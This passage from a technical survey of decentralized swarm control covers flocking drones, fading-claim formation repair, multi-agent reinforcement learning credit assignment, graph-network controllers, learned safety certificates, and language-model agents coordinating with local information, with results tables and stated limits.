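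The score was the product of six numbers between 0 and 1 that measured how well the drones avoided collisions, avoided walls, flew in the same direction, kept up speed, stayed in large groups and left no drone isolated. The best scores were 0.92 at 4 metres per second and 0.80 at 8. A perfect score of 1 was impossible because a flock has to slow down and turn at a wall.

Drones in the tuned flocks still collided occasionally when the team repeated the simulations. The search needs a score that falls gradually, so a few collisions lowered it only slightly, while packing the drones closely improved other parts of the score. The researchers therefore increased the spacing by hand before flying real drones.

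Vásárhelyi and colleagues flew 30 real drones at up to 8 metres per second, with no central control, in a bounded area with obstacles. Their results for higher speeds come only from simulation, where the drones needed more information. At 32 metres per second, a drone covered 32 metres before a message reached it, so the team raised the communication range from 80 to 320 metres.

### Flights since then

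In a flock, all the drones head the same way. In *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones* (2023), Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues studied drones that each have their own destination and must avoid the others on the way. They flew 100 drones and called them the largest autonomous swarm ever. According to the 2024 journal version, which has the same title, the drones shared a circle 250 metres wide, and simulations of the same method remained stable with up to 5,000 drones.

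*Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025) reports outdoor experiments with ten drones, each of which responded to only a few influential neighbours. One setting controlled how strongly a drone aligned with those neighbours, and another controlled how strongly it was attracted to them. Changing these settings moved the group sharply from milling about together to travelling in one direction. Near the transition, the group responded best to outside disturbances, but its common direction also fluctuated most. A designer who wants a flock to react quickly to a threat may therefore have to accept a less steady course. The evidence for this trade-off comes from the flights combined with simulations based on a calibrated model of the drones.

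### How much information is enough?

Three papers from late 2026 measured what happens when agents get less information. Only one of them used real robots.

In *Trend formation with sparse global sampling* (Sankar, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), each agent picks a few others at random at each update and calculates the centre of their positions. If that point is more than a set distance away, the agent turns towards it. In simulations with thousands of agents, all of them ended up moving along one line, and they generally did so sooner with smaller samples, down to two.

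The errors in the estimates cause the alignment. If the group is slightly stretched in one direction, the estimated centres are more spread out in that direction, and agents that turn towards them tend to stretch the group further. A large sample averages out these errors, which weakens the effect. Alignment also fails if agents travel too far between updates, because some overshoot and keep circling the rest.

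This result only shows that the agents align along a shared axis, so half can be flying east and half west. The measure of order is the magnitude of the average of e^(2iθ), where θ is an agent's heading. Doubling the angle makes opposite headings count as the same. The samples are small but not local, since an agent may need the position of another agent on the far side of the group. With 4,000 agents and samples of two, an update takes 8,000 position reports instead of about 16 million, but a short-range radio could not deliver the reports from distant agents.

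The hardware test used up to 15 wheeled robots. An overhead camera tracked them, and a central computer drew the samples and worked out each robot's heading. The rule therefore worked with real motors, but the trial did not show that the robots could run it by themselves. Larger samples reduced the final order on the real robots but not in simulation. Sankar and colleagues attribute this to mechanical noise.

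Sensing radius matters more when agents have to regulate a property of the whole group. Niu and Notomista (2026), in *PDE-Constrained MPC of Motility-Induced Phase Separation in Robotic Swarms*, simulated 500 vibrating robots, each 3 millimetres across, in an arena with a flat area 130 millimetres wide. The robots slow down when they collide, so they tend to form clusters, and changing their vibration makes them gather or spread out. The aim was to hold clustering at a chosen level, with each robot estimating the current level from the robots it could detect.

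With a radius of 3.5 millimetres, a robot detects little more than the robots it touches, so its estimate contains almost no information about the group. Calibration can't fix this, because a robot in a tiny cluster may detect the same thing as one in a huge cluster. Errors generally shrank as the radius grew. At 40 millimetres, the robots gathered when commanded to, though more slowly than under central control. When the target changed to a more dispersed state, none of the controllers spread them out properly in the remaining 100 seconds.

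A sensing range of 40 millimetres was therefore only partly enough, even though a circle of that radius covers up to 38% of the flat area. Niu and Notomista suggest that robots could combine their local density measurements by consensus. The robots would then need less sensing range, but they would have to exchange messages.

### Claims that fade

Horaira (2026), in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims*, asks what drones need to know when some of them disappear without warning. In the simulations, 34 drones must fill 34 places in a picture. A drone claims a place and renews its claim at every time step, and neighbours pass the claims on. Unlike a brick, which remains useful after the robot that placed it breaks, a destroyed drone's claim would keep its place empty for ever if it didn't fade. Claims therefore lose half their strength about every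 18 steps unless the owner renews them.

The places are also ranked by importance so that the first few always give an evenly spread version of the picture. When important places become free, the remaining drones move up into them, so they never have to count how many are left.

The table compares four methods. In the hardest conditions, radio reached ten drone radii, half of all messages failed to arrive, and drones had only partial information. Repair time, measured under normal conditions, is the median number of steps to restore 90% of the important places after half the drones vanished.

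| Method | Formed the picture in the hardest conditions | Repair time |
|---|---|---|
| Fading claims, partly random choice of place | 98% | 186 |
| Fading claims, always the best-looking place | 99% | 128 |
| Claims that never fade | 5% | No repair rule |
| Central planner with full information | 100% | 27 |

The fading claims account for most of the difference, and random choice adds little. But on shapes that Horaira had not used for tuning, the success rate in the hardest conditions was 98% with random choice and 88% without it.

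Drones spend much of the repair time waiting, because a place counts as free only after the old claim has fallen below 5% of full strength, which takes about 79 steps. Faster fading would shorten the wait, but drones would more often mistake a neighbour with a bad radio link for a dead one. The theorem about one possible crash stems from the same problem, that a silent neighbour may be dead or just hard to reach. In a separate test with very short radio range and 80% of messages lost, claims that never fade did best, with 97% success against 77%.

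A separate safety rule keeps each drone on its own side of the midline between it and any nearby drone, with a margin for noise. All 720 test runs without this rule had collisions. When drones using the fading claims and random choice also followed the rule, they overlapped in 5 of 21,088 runs, always by less than 1% of a drone's width. Drones following the rule provably never collide as long as each has a safe position to move to, but a drone may not have one in a dense jam.

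The method also needs a lot of communication, because each message lists every place in the picture. With 300 drones, each had about 37 neighbours, so it could receive some 11,000 entries per step. The simulation did not limit bandwidth.

### Why large swarms still have central control

According to *Drone swarms* (2026), the largest real swarms, in light shows and military operations, are centrally controlled, although most scientists imagine future swarms organising themselves like bees. In 2018, Vásárhelyi and colleagues cited shows by Intel and Ehang with more than 1,000 drones each. Central planning suits light shows because the organisers know every movement in advance and can check all the paths before take-off.

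In 2018, Rossi and colleagues reviewed coordination algorithms and judged only a few to be mature and field-tested. Those few either exchanged very simple information, such as positions, or relied on central computation. The reviewers classed averaging, the Kilobot method and the termite-inspired method as demonstrated on hardware but not in the field. They suggested that the main obstacle may be the difficulty of predicting and certifying how a whole distributed system will behave, and they recommended formal proofs and standard test-beds.

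Balázs and colleagues reply that the limits on the size of an autonomous swarm are "purely financial, not technical", and cite their simulations with thousands of drones. This is a good answer to the worry that local rules stop working in large groups, but a weaker one on certification, because simulations can miss problems that real robots have. The Kilobots had faults that the idealised models had left out, and Vásárhelyi's team had to space its drones more widely than its own simulations had favoured. Anyone approving a large swarm to fly near people would want evidence from many real flights, and much of the money would have to go on those flights.

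## Local rules learned from data, from 2016

People wrote the formula for every rule described so far, even when a computer tuned its numbers, as with the flock of 30 drones. A computer can also find the rule itself. The designer gives each agent a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers that turns the agent's observations into an action. A training program then adjusts the numbers until the agents do well in simulation. Researchers call the resulting rule a policy.

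The limits on the agents' information apply only when the policy runs. During training, a simulator can give the training program every drone's position and next action. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016) was an early use of this approach with deep neural networks. In one of its two methods, agents exchange real numbers during training, and the training program traces a receiver's error back to the message that led to it, so the sender can learn to send a more useful one. After training, the agents can send only a limited set of discrete messages.

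*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) traces the approach to the team theory of the 1950s, in which members also plan together and then act separately. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the dominant approach for cooperative agents. Finding the best joint rules is intractable in general, so these methods look for good rules without guaranteeing the best ones.

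### Working out which agent helped

In reinforcement learning, agents try actions, and the training program makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. A cooperative team usually gets one reward for everything its members did, so the program also has to determine who contributed, which is called the credit assignment problem.

Suppose three drones each choose at random between area A, worth 10, and area B, worth 6, and extra drones in an area add nothing. The team gets 14 on average. In one trial, drones 1 and 2 go to A, drone 3 goes to B, and the team gets 16. If the program compares the reward with the average, it credits every drone with +2, although either drone 1 or drone 2 could have gone to B and the team would still have got 16.

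The problem gets worse as the team grows. If 20 drones each add 1 to the shared reward or subtract 1 from it at random, the combined contribution of any 19 has a standard deviation of about 4.4, which hides most of the effect of the remaining drone's choice.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, address this with a method called COMA. All the agents run the same policy network, which remembers what each agent has observed and done. A second network, the critic, exists only during training. The program repeats four steps:

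1. It runs the team with the current policy and records the full state, every agent's observations and actions, and the rewards.
2. It adjusts the critic to predict the team's total future reward from the full state and all the agents' actions.
3. For each agent, it subtracts from the critic's prediction the average prediction over that agent's possible actions, weighted by how often the policy would choose them. The other agents' actions stay fixed.
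4. It makes the agent's action more likely if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative.

If Q is the critic's prediction and π_i(b) is the probability that agent i chooses action b, the difference in step 3 is

Q(state, all actions) − Σ_b π_i(b) · Q(state, all actions, with agent i's replaced by b).

In the trial with three drones, drone 3 gets 16 − (½ · 16 + ½ · 10) = 3, while drones 1 and 2 get 0. This is much like rewarding each agent for its marginal contribution, except that the comparison is with the agent's usual behaviour instead of its absence.

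Subtracting the average removes noise that comes from the other agents without biasing the learning. The average is the same whichever action the agent took, and the agent's action probabilities always sum to 1, so subtracting it from the value of every action does not change the learning update on average.

The critic also keeps the calculation small by taking the other agents' actions as input and giving one prediction for each action of the agent in question. With five agents and ten actions each, it has 10 outputs instead of 100,000.

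Foerster and colleagues prove that the policy converges to a local optimum if, among other conditions, the critic learns sufficiently faster than the policy and has a suitable form. A local optimum can still be poor, as in Witsenhausen's problem. Training also does not give a drone access to the critic's information. If the drone cannot distinguish two situations that call for different actions, training with even a perfect critic can only produce the best compromise between them.

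### Learned and hand-coded rules in a game

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft. Each unit was an agent that could see only as far as its weapons reached. For comparison, they wrote a simple rule in which units run into range and attack one enemy at a time until it dies. They also trained agents with critics that had only local information. The table gives the percentage of battles won.

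| Team | Hand-coded rule | Better of two local-critic methods | COMA, average run | COMA, best run | Hand-coded rule with full view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 56 | 87 | 98 | 74 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 63 | 81 | 95 | 98 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 57 | 82 | 98 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 63 | 27 | 47 | 65 | 68 |

The central critic improved the results for every team, even though the agents had no access to it during the battles. COMA beat the simple hand-coded rule by a wide margin in three of the four cases. In the fourth, where the team had two kinds of unit, the average training run did worse than the rule, and the best of 35 runs only just beat it. A designer with an accurate simulator can pick the best of many runs, but can't rely on any single run to do well.

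All the agents share one network, but its input includes each agent's number, so they are not anonymous. The researchers found that the main obstacle to larger teams was the difficulty of exploring enough combinations of actions, not the central critic.

The other main family of methods learns a separate value function for each agent and combines them into one for the team. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value under its own value function. In the simplest version, the team's value is the sum of the agents' values. A sum cannot represent even two drones choosing between A and B. The values of "both at A" and "both at B" would have to add up to the same total as the values of the two split outcomes, but the totals are 16 and 32. Later methods allow more complicated combinations.

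### Graph neural networks

If a good central controller already exists, local agents can learn to imitate it instead of learning by trial and error. Tolstaya, Paulos and colleagues (2019) did this for flocking in *Learning Decentralized Controllers for Robot Swarms with Graph Neural Networks*. Their central controller matches each drone's velocity to all the others' and keeps the drones apart. The learned controller has to produce similar accelerations from what neighbours send.

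Each drone builds a short list of K entries:

- the first is its own current observation;
- the second is the sum of its neighbours' observations from one step ago;
- the third is the sum of the second entries its neighbours held one step ago, and so on.

Suppose four drones in a line have the constant values 2, 4, 9 and 5, and K is 3. Drone 1's list is 2, 4 and 11. The 11 comes from drone 2, which added the values of its neighbours, drones 1 and 3. Drone 1 could therefore work out that drone 3 has the value 9, but it has no information about drone 4. If drone 2 had two neighbours besides drone 1, drone 1 could work out only the sum of their values and could not tell 9 and 1 from 5 and 5.

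With K entries, a drone receives information from up to K − 1 links away. This information is one step older for each link it crosses, and it arrives only as totals. Running for longer does not extend this range, although drones can still influence more distant ones indirectly through their movements. In the flocking experiments, each drone's observations already compared it with its neighbours, so K = 1 used the same information as an ordinary local flocking rule.

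Every drone used the same neural network to turn the list into an acceleration. The list contained 6K numbers regardless of the number of neighbours or the size of the flock. A designer can therefore train the controller on one flock and install it in another of any size. Gama, Tolstaya and Ribeiro (2020), in *Graph Neural Networks for Decentralized Controllers*, attribute this good transfer to two properties: renaming the agents doesn't change what each one does, and small changes to the graph have only a limited effect on the output.

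A controller that can run on a group of any size won't necessarily perform well at every size. Tolstaya and colleagues trained theirs on flocks of 100, and in simulation it worked just as well with 150. With a communication radius of 1 metre, the ordinary local rule let the flock scatter, while the learned rule with K = 3 kept it together. Controllers with K from 2 to 4 had about a tenth of the velocity disagreement of one with K = 1. But with a radius of 4 metres, the ordinary rule performed better than all the learned ones.

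Recordings of a central expert's flights do not show a learner that imitates it how to correct a beginner's mistakes, because the expert never makes them. Tolstaya and colleagues therefore let the learner fly part of the time during training and recorded what the expert would have done in the resulting situations.

A small group that moved too fast could still fly out of range and never rejoin the others because, unlike the 1999 gathering rule, the method does nothing to preserve links. In a more realistic simulator with up to 50 quadrotors, a K = 4 controller trained on idealised drones did worse than one trained in the simulator itself. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Decentralized Flocking Controllers with Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Network*, found that delayed information from distant drones can leave a flock in small clusters. Their controller also uses the recent history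 of each drone's immediate neighbours.

### Learned safety certificates

A barrier function does for safety what a Lyapunov function does for convergence. It is a quantity h that is positive in safe situations, and the controller may let it fall but never below zero. The usual condition is

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. Let h be a drone's distance from a wall and let α be 1 per second. At 3 metres the drone may approach at up to 3 metres per second, and at half a metre at only 0.5. It can never reach the wall.

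This h works if the drone can change its speed instantly. At 10 metres the condition allows a speed of 10 metres per second, but a drone that can brake at only 4 metres per second squared needs 12.5 metres to stop. A valid h has to account for speed and braking, and such an h is hard to write for many drones with realistic motion.

*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) uses graph neural networks to learn both the barrier function h and the controller. Each agent's h depends only on neighbours and obstacles within its sensing radius. A neighbour's influence on h fades smoothly to zero at the edge of that radius, so h does not jump when neighbours enter or leave it.

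They prove that a team of any size stays safe if h is a valid barrier function, every agent's h starts at zero or above, and the controller always satisfies the condition on dh/dt. The same h can serve every team because each agent's condition involves only its neighbours and the agents that affect those neighbours' actions. However, h is valid only if the condition holds for every large enough team, so the theorem does not show that a function learned from eight agents is valid.

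During training, the program simulates eight agents and labels a situation as safe if the current controller avoids collisions for a fixed number of further steps, usually 32. It labels collisions as unsafe and leaves other situations unlabelled. It then adjusts h so that h is positive in safe situations, is negative in unsafe ones, and never falls too fast. Meanwhile, a central calculation finds the smallest change to a simple goal-seeking controller that satisfies the condition for all agents, and the local controller learns to imitate the result.

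These checks test h only in the situations in the training data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that verifying the learned networks everywhere is difficult, if not impossible. The theorem applies only if the certificate is valid, and the evidence that the learned certificate works comes from experiments.

That evidence is good but falls well short of a guarantee. In one set of simulations, more than 98% of agents reached their goals without a collision in teams of 256 and 1,024, among 128 obstacles. In more crowded tests with over 1,000 agents, the share that avoided collisions was lower, though still above 80%. Some of these collisions may have happened because agents started outside the region the theorem covers, but a certificate that often does not apply is little more reassuring than a wrong one. On real hardware, six small drones swapped places 32 times without a collision, but with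 so few trials, a true failure rate of up to about 9% per trial is still plausible. The controller also ran on a laptop rather than on the drones.

One hand-made certificate, which used a braking curve like the one in the 30-drone flock, kept nearly 100% of agents safe, but many never reached their goals because they braked fully whenever they could not satisfy all their constraints. A reinforcement-learning method that only penalised collisions got nearly every agent to its goal, but its agents collided more often as the space filled up. GCBF+ did better overall than either, although its agents increasingly blocked each other in dense crowds.

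### Language models with only a local view

Researchers have also tested large language models, the programs behind chatbots, as the agents in a group. Each copy of the model reads a description of what one agent can observe and writes that agent's next action or message. This lets designers try tasks they can describe in words but have no local rule for.

*Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (2025) introduced SwarmBench, a set of grid-based tasks that includes pursuing a target, foraging, flocking and moving an object together. Each agent sees only its surroundings and can communicate only locally. The language models showed some ability to coordinate but generally struggled, especially under strict limits on sight and messages. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a different test with the same name, which measures how well a model directs a team of other agents.

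*AgentsNet* (2025) tests models on five classic problems from distributed computing: colouring a network, electing a leader, reaching consensus, pairing up neighbours, and choosing a small set of agents that touches every link. The models still had difficulty coordinating.

*Silo-Bench* (2026) divides the data for a question among the agents, who must combine their parts to answer correctly. The agents have no assigned roles and can decide how to communicate. Across 54 configurations, performance collapsed as the tasks became more complex and the teams larger.

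All three papers came out before the strongest models of late 2026. Models have improved greatly since, so the papers' results are weak evidence about what current models can do. They do show that a model that is capable alone may still work badly in a group.

### Waggle

In *Waggle*, Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a single rule for all the agents in a group. Each agent runs an identical copy of it on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The agents have no names or roles and are not told the size of the group.

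At each step, an agent reads the task, its own data, a suggested action, its current commitment and the messages from its neighbours. It then gives a single reply containing its action, its outgoing messages and any change to its commitment. Messages include scores for how new a claim is, how much evidence supports it and how much contradicts it. Messages also expire, like the fading claims in Horaira's drone simulations.

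The table shows the percentage of Silo-Bench cases each method solved. The hand-coded rule also uses messages that expire, and the distilled agents learned from a larger model's reasoning.

| Method | 16 agents | 32 agents | 64 agents | Hardest tasks, 64 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 10.7 | 9.8 | 11.7 | 5.0 |
| Hand-coded rule | 77.6 | 69.7 | 15.0 | 4.5 |
| Distilled agents | 79.0 | 69.0 | 43.7 | 11.3 |
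| Waggle | 86.3 | 79.0 | 58.2 | 17.1 |

Waggle's advantage over the hand-coded rule is modest up to 32 agents and large at 64. On the hardest tasks, though, its performance falls from 76.6% with 16 agents to 64.5% with 32 and 17.1% with 64. Each agent has three links, so up to 93 others can be within five links of it. The agents had nine rounds, so distance alone may not explain the drop. Zou and colleagues say that proposals based on private information can be redundant, contradictory or out of date when the group combines them.

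The 58.2% figure is imprecise. In the paper's other tests with 64 agents, which used different cases or newly trained copies of Waggle, it solved between 68% and 71%. The hand-coded rule stayed at about 15% in a second test, so the large gap between them is real. When the researchers doubled the group to 128 agents without retraining, Waggle fell from 68.5% to 56.8% and the hand-coded rule from 15.4% to 8.6%.

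Waggle also had the best average score on SwarmBench, though with 16 agents its lead over the next method may have been due to chance. Exchanging messages can also lower scores. With 64 agents pursuing a target, a group without messages scored 7.00, one that exchanged ordinary messages scored 0.99, and Waggle scored 8.23.

### How Waggle learns

In the first stage of training, the larger model GPT-4o made a decision for each of 6,912 local views, and the small model learned to imitate these decisions. GPT-4o saw only one agent's view at a time, so unlike COMA's critic, it had no information about the rest of the group.

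The second stage continues the imitation and adds two objectives. The network is trained to make the same decision when the program shuffles the order of an agent's messages and renames the channels they came from. It is also trained to predict how the agent's situation will change at the next step, using recordings of complete runs. These objectives need extra parts of the network, which are removed before the agents run.

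In a paired comparison with 64 agents, imitation alone achieved most of the full method's performance, solving 67.5% of Silo-Bench cases compared with 71.1%. The full method's additional objectives had a clearer effect on consistency, raising agreement between decisions on renamed versions of the same view from 72.4% to 95.2%. When new evidence contradicted the group's answer, the group dropped that answer and built a supported replacement in 88.5% of cases, up from 80.0%.

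### Symmetry still applies

Zou and colleagues prove that if the policy and the software around it do not depend on the agents' arbitrary names, renaming the agents changes only which name is attached to each action. The old symmetry argument against leader election therefore applies to any such deterministic group, no matter how intelligent the model is.

They tested this on 18 networks adapted from AgentsNet. Giving each agent a private random number raised the average score for electing a leader from 0.50 to 0.80. The average gain was 0.49 on the ten networks where symmetry hindered the election and 0.06 on the other eight.

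The trained model satisfies the theorem's condition only approximately. Its complete output stayed the same, apart from the names, in about 90% of the renamed views. The differences in the other views might sometimes break a symmetry by accident, but a designer could not rely on that.

### What the fixed software contributes

Much of Waggle is software that does not learn. It prepares each agent's view, suggests an action based on the agent's own data, checks whether the agent has enough evidence to commit, rejects illegal decisions, and delivers and deletes messages. To separate the software's contribution from the model's, Zou and colleagues kept the software and changed only what made the decisions. The table gives results for 64 agents on Silo-Bench and the number of times groups recovered from contradictory evidence in 40 separate tests.

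| Source of decisions | Cases solved | Recoveries out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.6% | 38 |
| Waggle | 68.2% | 36 |
| Same small model, untrained | 39.2% | 23 |
| Fixed rule | 27.6% | 14 |
| Own data only, no messages | 11.2% | 1 |
| Random legal decisions | 9.3% | 1 |

The software achieves almost nothing without good decisions. Training the small model added 29 percentage points, and GPT-4o did even better without being trained for the task. A stronger current model might therefore do well in the same software, though at a higher cost.

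Recoveries fell from 36 to 0 when the researchers removed the parts of the software that handle contradictions, and also when they made agents' commitments irreversible. Both results follow almost by definition, because the researchers count a recovery only if a contradiction makes the group reopen its commitment. Letting messages last indefinitely was a fairer test, and it reduced recoveries only to 33.

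Waggle also relies on assumptions that a hostile agent could exploit. On SwarmBench it requires support for a claim through at least two channels but does not check whether both trace back to the same source, so one false report that reaches an agent through two neighbours can count as two. Unlike trimming rules, Waggle has no guarantee of how many faulty neighbours it can tolerate. It copes better with ordinary faults. When a fifth of messages failed to arrive, the quality of its results fell by about 10%.

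### When learning is worth it

A derived rule is hard to beat on a task it fits. Waggle scored 0.80 in the leader election test. Electing the agent with the lowest number would have succeeded every time, because the agents had distinct random numbers and enough rounds for messages to cross the network. On six Silo-Bench tasks with only four or eight agents, the hand-coded rule solved every case and Waggle solved 97.9%.

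Most published comparisons do not include a rule that somebody has derived for the task. The hand-coded rules for StarCraft and Silo-Bench are simple and were made up without proofs, so beating them shows only that learning can do better than a programmer's quick attempt. However, nobody has derived rules for most tasks, and Waggle handled all 30 Silo-Bench tasks with one policy.

The case for learning is stronger when observations are complicated. The derived flocking rules assume that a drone already knows its neighbours' positions and velocities. *VGAI* (2020) instead trained a network to turn camera images into information that drones exchange and use to steer. A formula that goes directly from pixels to an acceleration would be very difficult to write. Agents in Silo-Bench similarly have to decide which parts of their data matter to the others.

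Derived rules have the advantage when a team will be larger than any that has been tested. The theorem about averaging applies to a million drones as well as to three, provided that the links meet its conditions. A designer could not have predicted from Waggle's results with 32 agents how badly it would do on the hardest tasks with 64. Derived rules also need much less computation. Averaging takes a few additions per agent at each step, while Waggle made about 577 calls to a language model in one Silo-Bench case with 64 agents.

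A designer can combine a learned policy with a proven barrier function by letting the policy propose each action and then changing that action only as much as the function requires. Safety would then depend on the proof and on accurate sensors and motors, not on how well the policy had learned. The agents would probably still show some of the caution that kept agents from reaching their goals under Zhang and colleagues' hand-made controllers.
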